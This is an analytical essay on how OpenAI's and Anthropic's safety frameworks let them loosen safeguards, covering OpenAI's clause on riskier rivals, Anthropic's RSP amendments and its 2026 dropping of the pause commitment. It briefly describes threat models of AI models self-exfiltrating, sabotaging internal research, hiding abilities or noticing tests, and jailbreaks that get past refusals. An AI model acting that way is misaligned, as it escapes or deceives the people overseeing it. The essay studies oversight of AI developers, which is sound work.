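OpenAI itself must "rigorously confirm" that a rival's conduct has changed the situation. It can see when a rival releases a model, and it can buy access to test the model's capabilities. But it can't see much of the rival's protection, including user monitoring and defences against theft. The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, whose capabilities are hidden too. OpenAI has since complained that it has to make safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply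 comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has announced a change, but if it hasn't, they can't tell whether anything has changed. Employees are better placed because they may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, with some limits, and can report breaches internally. OpenAI didn't say whether it has to announce a change before making it, or how much detail it would give.

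OpenAI itself also judges whether overall risk would meaningfully rise. The same people decide on its releases, and OpenAI set no numerical threshold for "meaningfully".

OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and to share information that validates the claim, but it didn't say with whom. The promise to share information is also missing from OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which most people will have read instead of the full text. Even a reader who had the information would have to compare different kinds of safeguards. One company may screen its users carefully but secure its weights badly, while another does the reverse, and there is no agreed scale for ranking them.

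Under the conditions, OpenAI can't openly match a reckless competitor or give up safeguards in biology because someone else was careless about hacking. But apart from the announcement, an outsider has almost no way to tell whether OpenAI has met the conditions. Unlike the gold standard's exception, the clause also includes no promise to go back, so it doesn't oblige OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws the model.

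It is unclear how the clause applies to Critical, the highest risk level. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In the clause, OpenAI wrote only that it might adjust its safeguards and didn't mention releasing such a model. But its main commitment at the Critical level is to halt development, and a reader can't tell whether the halt counts as a safeguard that OpenAI may adjust.

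OpenAI can also loosen its safeguards without meeting the clause's conditions. When its advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient under the ordinary procedure, it considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those models are protected. A careless rival can therefore already lower the standard for a particular OpenAI release, without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it or promising to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI may not have intended this, but the group could use much of the flexibility the clause offers without invoking it.

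### Older escape clauses

The idea of an exception for rivals is as old as the frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the group was called ARC Evals, raised the worry that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a developer could reserve the right to keep scaling up (building ever more capable models) if it believed that the risks from others doing so were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The paper added that the developer should meanwhile work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

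METR says a developer that uses this exception should admit to its employees, its board and the authorities that it is doing so, that its scaling is "no longer safe", and that its systems are part of an immediate danger of catastrophe.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a narrower exception. In a footnote, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help defend against it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

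A year later, the footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) covered much more. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the footnote with recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now covers its commitments related to competitors.

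Google DeepMind and Meta accounted for rivals differently in their frameworks of February 2025. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it listed no conditions. Meta built the comparison into its thresholds, which a model crosses only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If people can do the same damage with a model that is already available, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold, so Meta doesn't need to relax its rules.

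OpenAI avoided that last problem by measuring High capability in biology against the tools of 2021, so a model doesn't count as less dangerous because competitors have caught up. It is also the only one of these developers that promised to keep its safeguards above the rival's level. Its clause is weakest in what it makes the company admit. A company following METR's text has to say that what it is doing is unsafe, which would alarm its customers and regulators, so it would hesitate to say it without good cause. OpenAI would instead announce that its change doesn't meaningfully raise the risk, which executives would find much easier and more tempting to say.

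### How careful firms could end up careless

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that all of its safety promises were open to change. Neither went into the four conditions, one of which is expressly meant to prevent such a race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms protect their models at level 10 on some agreed scale, and a fourth releases a model protected at level 4. If the three have all adopted OpenAI's clause, each may drop to 5 and still honestly say it is more protective than the rival. One firm's release would then have lowered the other three from 10 to 5, and if that firm slips to 3, they may follow it to 4.

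The condition slows the fall in safeguards, because no firm that follows it may sink to the level of the worst firm. But the floor still depends on the worst firm, not on the average or the firm's own past. OpenAI also did not say how important the rival has to be. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to be careless. If each of five rivals independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing an underprotected model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent, and with ten rivals it is 89 percent.

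The promise not to raise overall risk also has a weakness when several firms rely on it, because small increases that each firm could defend can add up. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2 percent a year, and a reckless release raises it to 10 percent. Four other, more cautious firms then relax their safeguards, and each adds one percentage point. The first raises the risk from 10 to 11 percent, an increase of a tenth, which it could call not meaningful. After the fourth, the risk is 14 percent, and the four firms have caused a third of the total increase.

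Before the reckless release, the same one-point increase would have raised the risk by half, from 2 percent to 3. A rule could address this by measuring every firm's change against the original 2 percent, or by capping the total that all firms may add. Either would require someone outside the firms to track the increases.

It still makes sense to consider marginal risk. In the same example, suppose one firm's safeguards prevented five points of risk when no unprotected model was available, because attackers had no alternative. After the reckless release, attackers can use the other model, and the safeguards prevent only one point. If the safeguards still delay as many releases and turn away as many customers, keeping all of them is much harder to justify. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is just as capable and will stay available. It is weaker if the rival later fixes the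 problem, in which case the lack of a promise to restore safeguards matters.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticized version 2 more broadly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted its provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, and found requests for testing in a few areas but no demands. OpenAI prioritized testing in three of the 24 categories of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT. Coggins and colleagues read the rival clause as raising OpenAI's tolerance for dangerous releases and never lowering it. They are right that it works in one direction, because OpenAI didn't promise to do better when a competitor does.

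The paper's main finding is less damning than it sounds, because it counts something as a "demand" only if nobody can work around it, and any voluntary policy would fail that test. The paper itself describes the framework as materially nothing more than a PDF file. Some of what it criticises also predates version 2. OpenAI said in 2023, in nearly the same words, that the CEO may decide without the advisory group, and it already allowed the release of models rated medium. The paper also objects that the CEO co-leads the board committee that oversees his decisions, but it relies on the 2024 announcement that set up the committee, and Sam Altman left the committee that September.

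The point about who decides still holds. The clause on riskier rivals gives a CEO who can already overrule his advisers another judgement to make when a competitor is probably taking his customers. Coggins and colleagues point out that the board's one public attempt to hold him to account, in 2023, failed.

### Why a conditional promise might be better

A company's promise to keep strong safeguards whatever its competitors do is hard to believe, because everyone can foresee a rival selling the same capability without them and can guess how the company will respond. A company that names this exception in advance gives up a promise few people believed and makes its remaining promises more credible. The impatient central bank in Barro and Gordon's model is in a similar position, and does better with a modest promise it can keep than with an ideal one it can't.

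A conditional promise can also influence the rival. Suppose two firms each choose every quarter whether to be careful or careless. If both are careful, each earns 6. If both are careless, each earns 4, because accidents frighten customers away from both. If only one is careless, it earns 8 by moving faster and the careful one earns 2. If a firm promises to be careful no matter what, its rival can earn 8 every quarter instead of 6 by being careless. If the firm promises to be careful only as long as the rival is, and the rival believes this, the rival can expect carelessness to earn it 8 for a short time and 4 afterwards.

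Whether a rival gains by being careless depends on how quickly the other firm responds. Over four quarters, a careful rival earns 24. A careless rival earns 20 if the other firm responds after one quarter (8, then 4 in each of the next three), but 28 if the response takes three quarters. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously what its competitor has done before it reacts, and that takes time.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective further weakens the threat. If it lets the careless rival earn 5 a quarter after the response instead of 4, and the response comes after two quarters, the rival earns 26 in total and cheating is profitable. With a full response at the same point, it would have earned exactly 24. The condition that protects the public from a race to the bottom therefore also makes the clause a weaker deterrent. It seems right to accept that, because the deterrent works by making another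 dangerous model less safe, and most of the people harmed would not be the rival's shareholders. But it means that rewarding restraint is not a strong argument for this clause.

Firms could also promise each other to be careful and penalise whoever breaks the promise. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model from evolutionary game theory in which firms race to develop a technology and higher-earning strategies become more common. They found that punishing every risky developer can backfire because it stops some risk-taking that is good for society. It worked better to let firms choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and to punish only those that signed and then broke it. This led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered, whether other firms or an institution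 imposed the penalties.

The penalty is essential because without it a firm could sign the agreement, benefit from its partners' caution and race ahead of them. OpenAI made its promise alone, and nobody has agreed to punish it for abusing the clause, or a rival for triggering it. The company has since moved towards the idea of an agreement. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI called in late 2026 for common standards, so that developers who put safety first would not be at a disadvantage. Common standards would also make the clause easier to apply, because developers would have a shared measure of whose safeguards are better. According to InfoCom, though, OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them.

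### Has OpenAI used it?

OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. It promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly, and no announcement has come to light. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it tightened its controls and paused any Astra work that did not meet them, according to Help Net Security.

The lack of an announcement under the clause is only moderate evidence that rivals have never affected OpenAI's safeguards. The advisory group can consider rivals' conduct in its ordinary decisions, and OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes about those decisions. Invoking the clause would attract press coverage and require the company to defend a comparison with a named or easily guessed competitor. Executives who wanted slightly weaker safeguards for one release would therefore have good reason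 to seek a favourable judgement from the advisory group instead of invoking the clause.

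## Anthropic's narrower revisions before 2026

A developer that can amend its own framework can loosen it without an escape clause. Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between September 2023 and the end of 2025. One change withdrew a promise to define the next safety level in advance. Another narrowed the list of employees Anthropic's security has to guard against, eight days before the company put that security standard into force. Anthropic didn't cite competitors as a reason for either change.

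### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic built its policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. In 2023, ASL-2 covered existing models. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic gave only a rough guess at ASL-4, because it expected any description of systems nobody had built to become outdated quickly.

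To fill the gap, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". These evaluations would give early warning by triggering at a level of ability slightly below the one Anthropic was worried about. If a model triggered them before the ASL-4 protections were ready, Anthropic would have to pause training. The commitment to pause beyond ASL-3 therefore depended on this promise, because Anthropic couldn't know when to pause without defined evaluations.

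At least one employee treated the promise as a reason to trust the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that it did, citing the commitment to work out the conditions for pausing after ASL-3 by the time the company reached that level.

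The wording then changed in stages:

| Version | Defining the next level | Insiders under the ASL-3 security standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests defined before training an ASL-3 model | No footnote on insiders; theft by non-state attackers must be "unlikely" |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | ASL-4 thresholds "forthcoming"; models checked against them before deployment | Controls for "most insider risk" |
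| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Promise dropped; Anthropic reviews all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | Same as in 2.0 |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Same as in 2.1 | Controls for "basic insider risk" |

In October 2024 Anthropic moved the deadline from before training to before deployment. This matters because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, which is why the 2023 policy had separate rules for merely possessing one. Anthropic's change log listed eleven changes it called the most notable, and the new deadline isn't among them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two texts, identifies another change missing from the log. The 2023 containment rules were meant to deal with models that escape by themselves as well as models that someone steals, but the 2024 rules deal only with security.

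One entry explains that Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical. That is a good reason, and rigid promises are least suited to the choice of tests.

In March 2025 Anthropic said openly that it had decided not to keep the promise. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so tying the definition of one level to the arrival of another would add needless complexity. Its own thresholds support this, since they leave it unclear what counts as an "ASL-3 model". A model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic requires ASL-3 security but not ASL-3 protection against misuse, while a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon requires both.

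But Anthropic could have kept the promise separately for each kind of danger, for instance by publishing its tests for the higher weapons threshold before any model came near the lower one. Its stated reason therefore accounts for the new wording better than for the missing deadline.

Anthropic delivered part of what it had promised. In the March revision it defined a higher weapons threshold, which a model reaches if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists roughly match a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It didn't publish warning-sign tests for that threshold. In May Anthropic still said only that it expected the threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, and that it would describe them in a future update before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. The deadline for describing the safeguards was now one level later than before. Anthropic never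 clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, as Williams and Freund point out, and it dropped them in 2026.

### Was the promise due?

On 22 May 2025, 52 days after the March revision, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It called this a precaution because it had not established that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. The 2023 promise would have come due once a model triggered the ASL-3 warning-sign tests, which Anthropic had deliberately set below that threshold. Opus 4 would probably have triggered them, since Anthropic couldn't rule out ASL-3 risks. But Anthropic had already replaced the promise, so it broke no rule in force.

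Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, so it did check the model against the higher threshold. But the public lost the chance to see the tests beforehand. A company that chooses its tests after seeing the model can unintentionally choose easier ones.

The change attracted little attention until the day of the release, when critics noticed that the promised definition was missing. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, whose log didn't mention the new deadline. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined ASL-4 capability thresholds, but the original promise had also covered the tests. The clearest public account of the decision was a paragraph in the March change log, which readers were unlikely to find unless they already suspected a change.

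### Which employees the security standard covers

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be able to stop criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, among others, from stealing a model's weights. A footnote limits which employees this covers. In the October 2024 and March 2025 versions, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The version of 14 May 2025 excluded every "sophisticated" insider, whether or not a foreign state was involved.

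Anthropic defined sophistication by access rather than skill. Basic insiders have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insiders have permanent access or can request temporary access. The sophisticated category therefore includes a junior engineer who can request access but not an expert hacker in the accounts department who can't. Anthropic still had to limit and monitor access to the weights, but it no longer had to show that its controls would stop the people with access.

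Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, welcomed the new protections in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet them. He also pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees could get this access, or which systems Anthropic meant. The change is minor if only a dozen people can get it, but if most of the technical staff can, Anthropic excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

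Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals) was a more likely cause than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they didn't change the risk much. For AI systems that do AI research, it mainly worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

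The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but a less likely route still adds to the risk. The point about numbers is weaker, because a single thief who posts the weights online gives everyone the unguarded access that Anthropic fears. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights each year. With 100 such employees, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent a year. With 1,000, it is nearly 10 percent. So Anthropic's argument depends on the number Greenblatt asked for, which the change log doesn't give.

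Opus 4 was close to the threshold when Anthropic made this change. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that the model was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks used as stand-ins for weapons work. It also says that when Anthropic launched Sonnet 3.7, the company said models in the near future might need the stronger protections, and that it began preparing them early.

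Missing the ASL-3 security standard might also have forced Anthropic to pause training as well as delay a launch. It had promised not to train models as capable as one that required ASL-3 security until it met that standard, whereas falling short on misuse protections wouldn't have stopped training. A pause wasn't certain, because the policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network.

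### Who approves an amendment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already required board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust for changes. In October 2024 Anthropic made the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, responsible for proposing changes. It also promised to publish each new version before it took effect and to record "any differences" in a change log. The log for the October 2024 revision did not record every difference, although Anthropic first made that promise in the same document. The May 2025 revision met both requirements, and its log quoted the old wording on insiders and explained the new wording.

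Critics asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed that the company could change the policy at any time, saying it rigorously follows a defined process. This answers the charge that the company could change the policy on a whim, since an executive who wanted to drop a safeguard overnight would have to persuade the board.

The amendment procedure doesn't answer the worry about temptation, because the whole company can be tempted at once. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, decide whether a model has passed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and settle any ambiguity in the text. The directors who approve amendments run the company that would bear the cost of a delay. The Trust is meant to be independent, but Anthropic only has to consult it and didn't promise to publish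 its advice. thezvi sees little reason to have much confidence in the Trust, given its composition and Anthropic's record. Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the board had voted on the insider change without assessing the argument for it.

The procedure also has no waiting period, so a change can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. If Anthropic had been required to give 30 days' notice, the March revision would have taken effect on 30 April, three weeks before the release of Opus 4, and the May revision on 13 June, three weeks after the release. Anthropic would then have had to meet the old insider standard, use interim measures, delay the release, or ask publicly for an exception. A waiting period would still let a company make changes for good reasons, but it would prevent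 the company from changing a rule just in time to comply with it.

### What the timing shows

When a developer changes a rule long before reaching a threshold, the change usually fits the explanation that it learned something, because keeping the old rule doesn't yet require it to give anything up. In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. A company learns this kind of thing by trying the rule, and no release is known to have depended on the change. But less frequent testing is also less work, so the early date doesn't prove a good motive.

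A change made just as a threshold arrives, like OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite, can fit either motive. The innocent explanation is often that someone has to work out the details for the first time. The phrase "most insider risk" can stay vague until a security engineer has to certify that the company has dealt with it and needs to know exactly who counts as an insider.

Both motives produce late changes, so a late date is weaker evidence of temptation than it looks. Suppose companies make 60 percent of their changes motivated by temptation, and 40 percent of those motivated by learning something, in the last two months before a threshold. If an observer initially thought the two motives equally likely, seeing a change in those months should raise their estimate for temptation to 60 percent. Confidence would require a much larger gap between the two figures.

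Anthropic probably didn't make the May change because of new evidence about the threat. It cited no new finding about insiders, and it had left the old footnote alone when it revised the policy six weeks earlier, although it already expected to need ASL-3 soon. That leaves two explanations: Anthropic only looked closely at the wording in May, or it found the old standard hard to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has since stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections took. Finding out that a safeguard takes a lot of effort is a kind of learning too, but it isn't evidence that the public can do without it. Anthropic defended the change only by arguing that the safeguard was unnecessary.

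The direction of a change also matters, because a company that is only correcting mistakes should find some of its rules too loose. Anthropic's March revision tightened the policy by adding the higher weapons threshold and loosened it by removing the promise about tests. The May revision only loosened the policy, though one change is too few to establish a pattern.

The most useful further evidence would be an assessment, made before 14 May, of Anthropic's controls against the old insider wording. If the controls would have passed, Anthropic gained nothing by the change and was probably only clarifying the text. If they would have failed, the next question is whether the release of Opus 4 or the training of its successor depended on passing. Dated drafts would show whether security staff proposed the exclusion before anyone had set a release date. For the ASL-4 promise, it would help to know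 whether Anthropic had usable tests for the higher weapons threshold in March 2025. If it did, it could easily have published an outline of them, and its reason for withdrawing the promise is harder to see.

Experts with no stake in the release could also judge whether excluding insiders with access was sensible. Anthropic knew whom to ask, because it had consulted people who were preparing a report for the research organisation RAND when it drew up its 2023 security measures. The Trust could ask for the assessments and drafts and publish a short finding without revealing security details, but the amendment procedure does not require it to.

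## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 amendments changed the details of its main promise but kept the promise itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect. The company cited competition as its reason, but the employee who led the rewrite gave a different one.

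### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. Several of its old promises are now recommendations:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
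| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and releasing dangerous models | Only with safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Delay promised in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Promised for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Safety levels for future models | Outlined, but never clearly defined | Replaced by a recommendation that developers argue convincingly that risk is low |
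| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of misaligned models | One threshold, at the higher level, with no such case promised |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but didn't lower any protection it already had. They also note that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain even the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

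Both remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse.

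Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, which is probably the most likely case. Uncertainty favoured pausing under the old policy, because Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate, but it now favours continuing, because Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors.

### Risk Reports

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover every released model and any unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks, including those that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. Unlike OpenAI under its clause on rivals, Anthropic must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

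The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. This gives the Trust a veto that it does not have over changes to the policy itself.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would keep readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements.

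The section on misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August builds an argument from numbered claims, each graded in words. Anthropic calls it "unlikely", for example, that its models have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models noticing tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

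A critic can dispute a particular step in an argument like this, which is harder with a bare announcement that a model is below a threshold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has done so, questioning the method while agreeing that the risk was low.

### The version now in force

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February 2026, and the latest known version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In April the company added that it may pause in situations the policy doesn't cover, and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. Later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose when it redacts a report, but narrowed the group that receives the full text, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

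Anthropic has also twice rewritten its definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall pace of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

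In July Anthropic specified that AI tools don't count as doubling the pace if they only make up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, if a chip shortage would have slowed progress to threefold a year without AI, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, the threshold wouldn't be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than a steady pace. But both promises to delay depend on this definition, so narrowing it makes them apply later.

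Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story.

### Pressure on the measurement

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He defended the rewrite on the day it appeared, speaking for himself, not the company. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company's success.

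Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws. He says it was not a response to models becoming very dangerous or to new doubts about strong regulation, which he had thought unlikely for some time. In his view, the original policies were meant to make companies build safeguards urgently, try out practices that lawmakers could later require, and build agreement about risks, and a long voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

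The flaw he describes most vividly is the old policy's effect on how Anthropic assessed its own models. The next thresholds would have required security against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Declaring one crossed could therefore have severely damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public.

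He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted it gone.

On 10 February 2026, before removing its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Pressure can affect judgements more easily when they are more subjective.

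Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company must pause if it thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The evidence is vague enough that staff can defend an estimate up to 20 points below what they believe, so they could privately put the chance at 40 percent and publish 25. Outsiders can't trust any published estimate just below 30, and the company pauses only when staff privately put the chance at 50 percent or more. If the company drops the rule, it has less reason to understate its estimates, so the public may learn that the figure is 40. But the company also no longer has to pause when staff put the chance at 50 percent or more.

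Dropping the rule is therefore worthwhile only if someone acts on the more honest estimates. Another solution would be to keep the rule and let an outsider make the estimate. The bank-closure trigger in Buol and Vaughan's article works this way, since supervisors measure a bank's capital themselves.

Karnofsky wants outside review too, but he calls it high-stakes and experimental. Reviewers would need access to very sensitive information, Anthropic could hardly rebut an unfair verdict without revealing secrets, and many potential reviewers have social or financial ties to its staff. These are good reasons to build up outside review gradually, but weaker reasons to drop the rule before that review exists.

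The rewritten policy still gives Anthropic some incentive not to call industry-wide risk high, though a much smaller one than the threat of a pause did. If Anthropic decides that the risk is high and uses competitors' conduct to justify continuing, it has to publish more and get approval from the board and the Trust.

### The grey zone

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping with weapons. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it.

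He now thinks METR's 2023 proposal, which he helped develop, was wrong to assume that a single threshold could come early enough for a company to avoid imposing serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act. A company that pauses while the risk is still unclear can't show others why they should pause too. He expects that it would look deluded and alarmist, and that its competitors would be energised and would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. He also argues that a leading company is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down, just as an offer of a draw is more credible from a player who is winning.

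This is a good argument against pausing to raise the alarm. It is weaker against pausing to protect people, because holding back a dangerous model prevents its misuse whether or not the company can prove the danger. To argue against that kind of pause, Karnofsky also needs to claim that other companies would soon offer the same capability, so his argument about the grey zone depends on his argument about rivals.

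In the ASL-3 case, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the danger was real, but its rule required it to add the protections anyway, and it kept selling the model. This rule for uncertain cases worked tolerably well because the company could meet its requirements.

Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, worries that without such a rule, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Karnofsky would reply that the old thresholds never matched the moment when the evidence became convincing. Even so, crossing a threshold obliged Anthropic to act at a particular time, and outsiders could see whether it did.

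### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky thinks targets work best when they are hard to meet but achievable, citing Anthropic's experience with ASL-3. He thinks the company made its models much harder to jailbreak on questions about weapons than it would have without something like the policy. Its researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy required robust protection. Busy teams across the company also had to install these filters, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. A public goal with the leadership's support made that cooperation possible. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he thinks it proves that a policy can drive this kind of work.

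He credits the policy with getting Anthropic to build up its security staff and limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But he worries that it neglected duller security work that would protect against many other threats.

Employees also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop skilled staff with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky says was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such people, and he believes Anthropic could probably have met that weaker standard without the limits on data. His account makes the insider change of May 2025 look less like a clarification, since on one reading of the old wording Anthropic could not realistically have met the standard in time.

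The plans for ASL-4 went worst. The goals were so distant that staff could either gamble on "Hail Marys" that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running 5 kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

Anthropic now sets its targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it met one of them, on finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The target may have motivated people or been too easy, and outsiders will struggle to tell which, because Anthropic both sets the targets and judges whether it has met them. Karnofsky thinks the embarrassment of missing a public goal drove most of Anthropic's earlier work on jailbreak protections, and that the threat of delay contributed little. That work is the best evidence for his theory,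 but Anthropic did it at a time when it had promised to delay models that lacked the protections. The roadmap will test his theory, because Anthropic hasn't promised to delay anything if it misses a target.

### Changing the promise early

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. He says the revision took a long and laborious year, and he wishes it had gone faster. He argues that if Anthropic had waited until a threshold was about to force a pause, it would have signaled to other developers that they can drop safety promises as soon as keeping them becomes inconvenient.

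He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its escape clause, and introducing the new one only then. But staff would have had two conflicting plans in the meantime, and he doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone.

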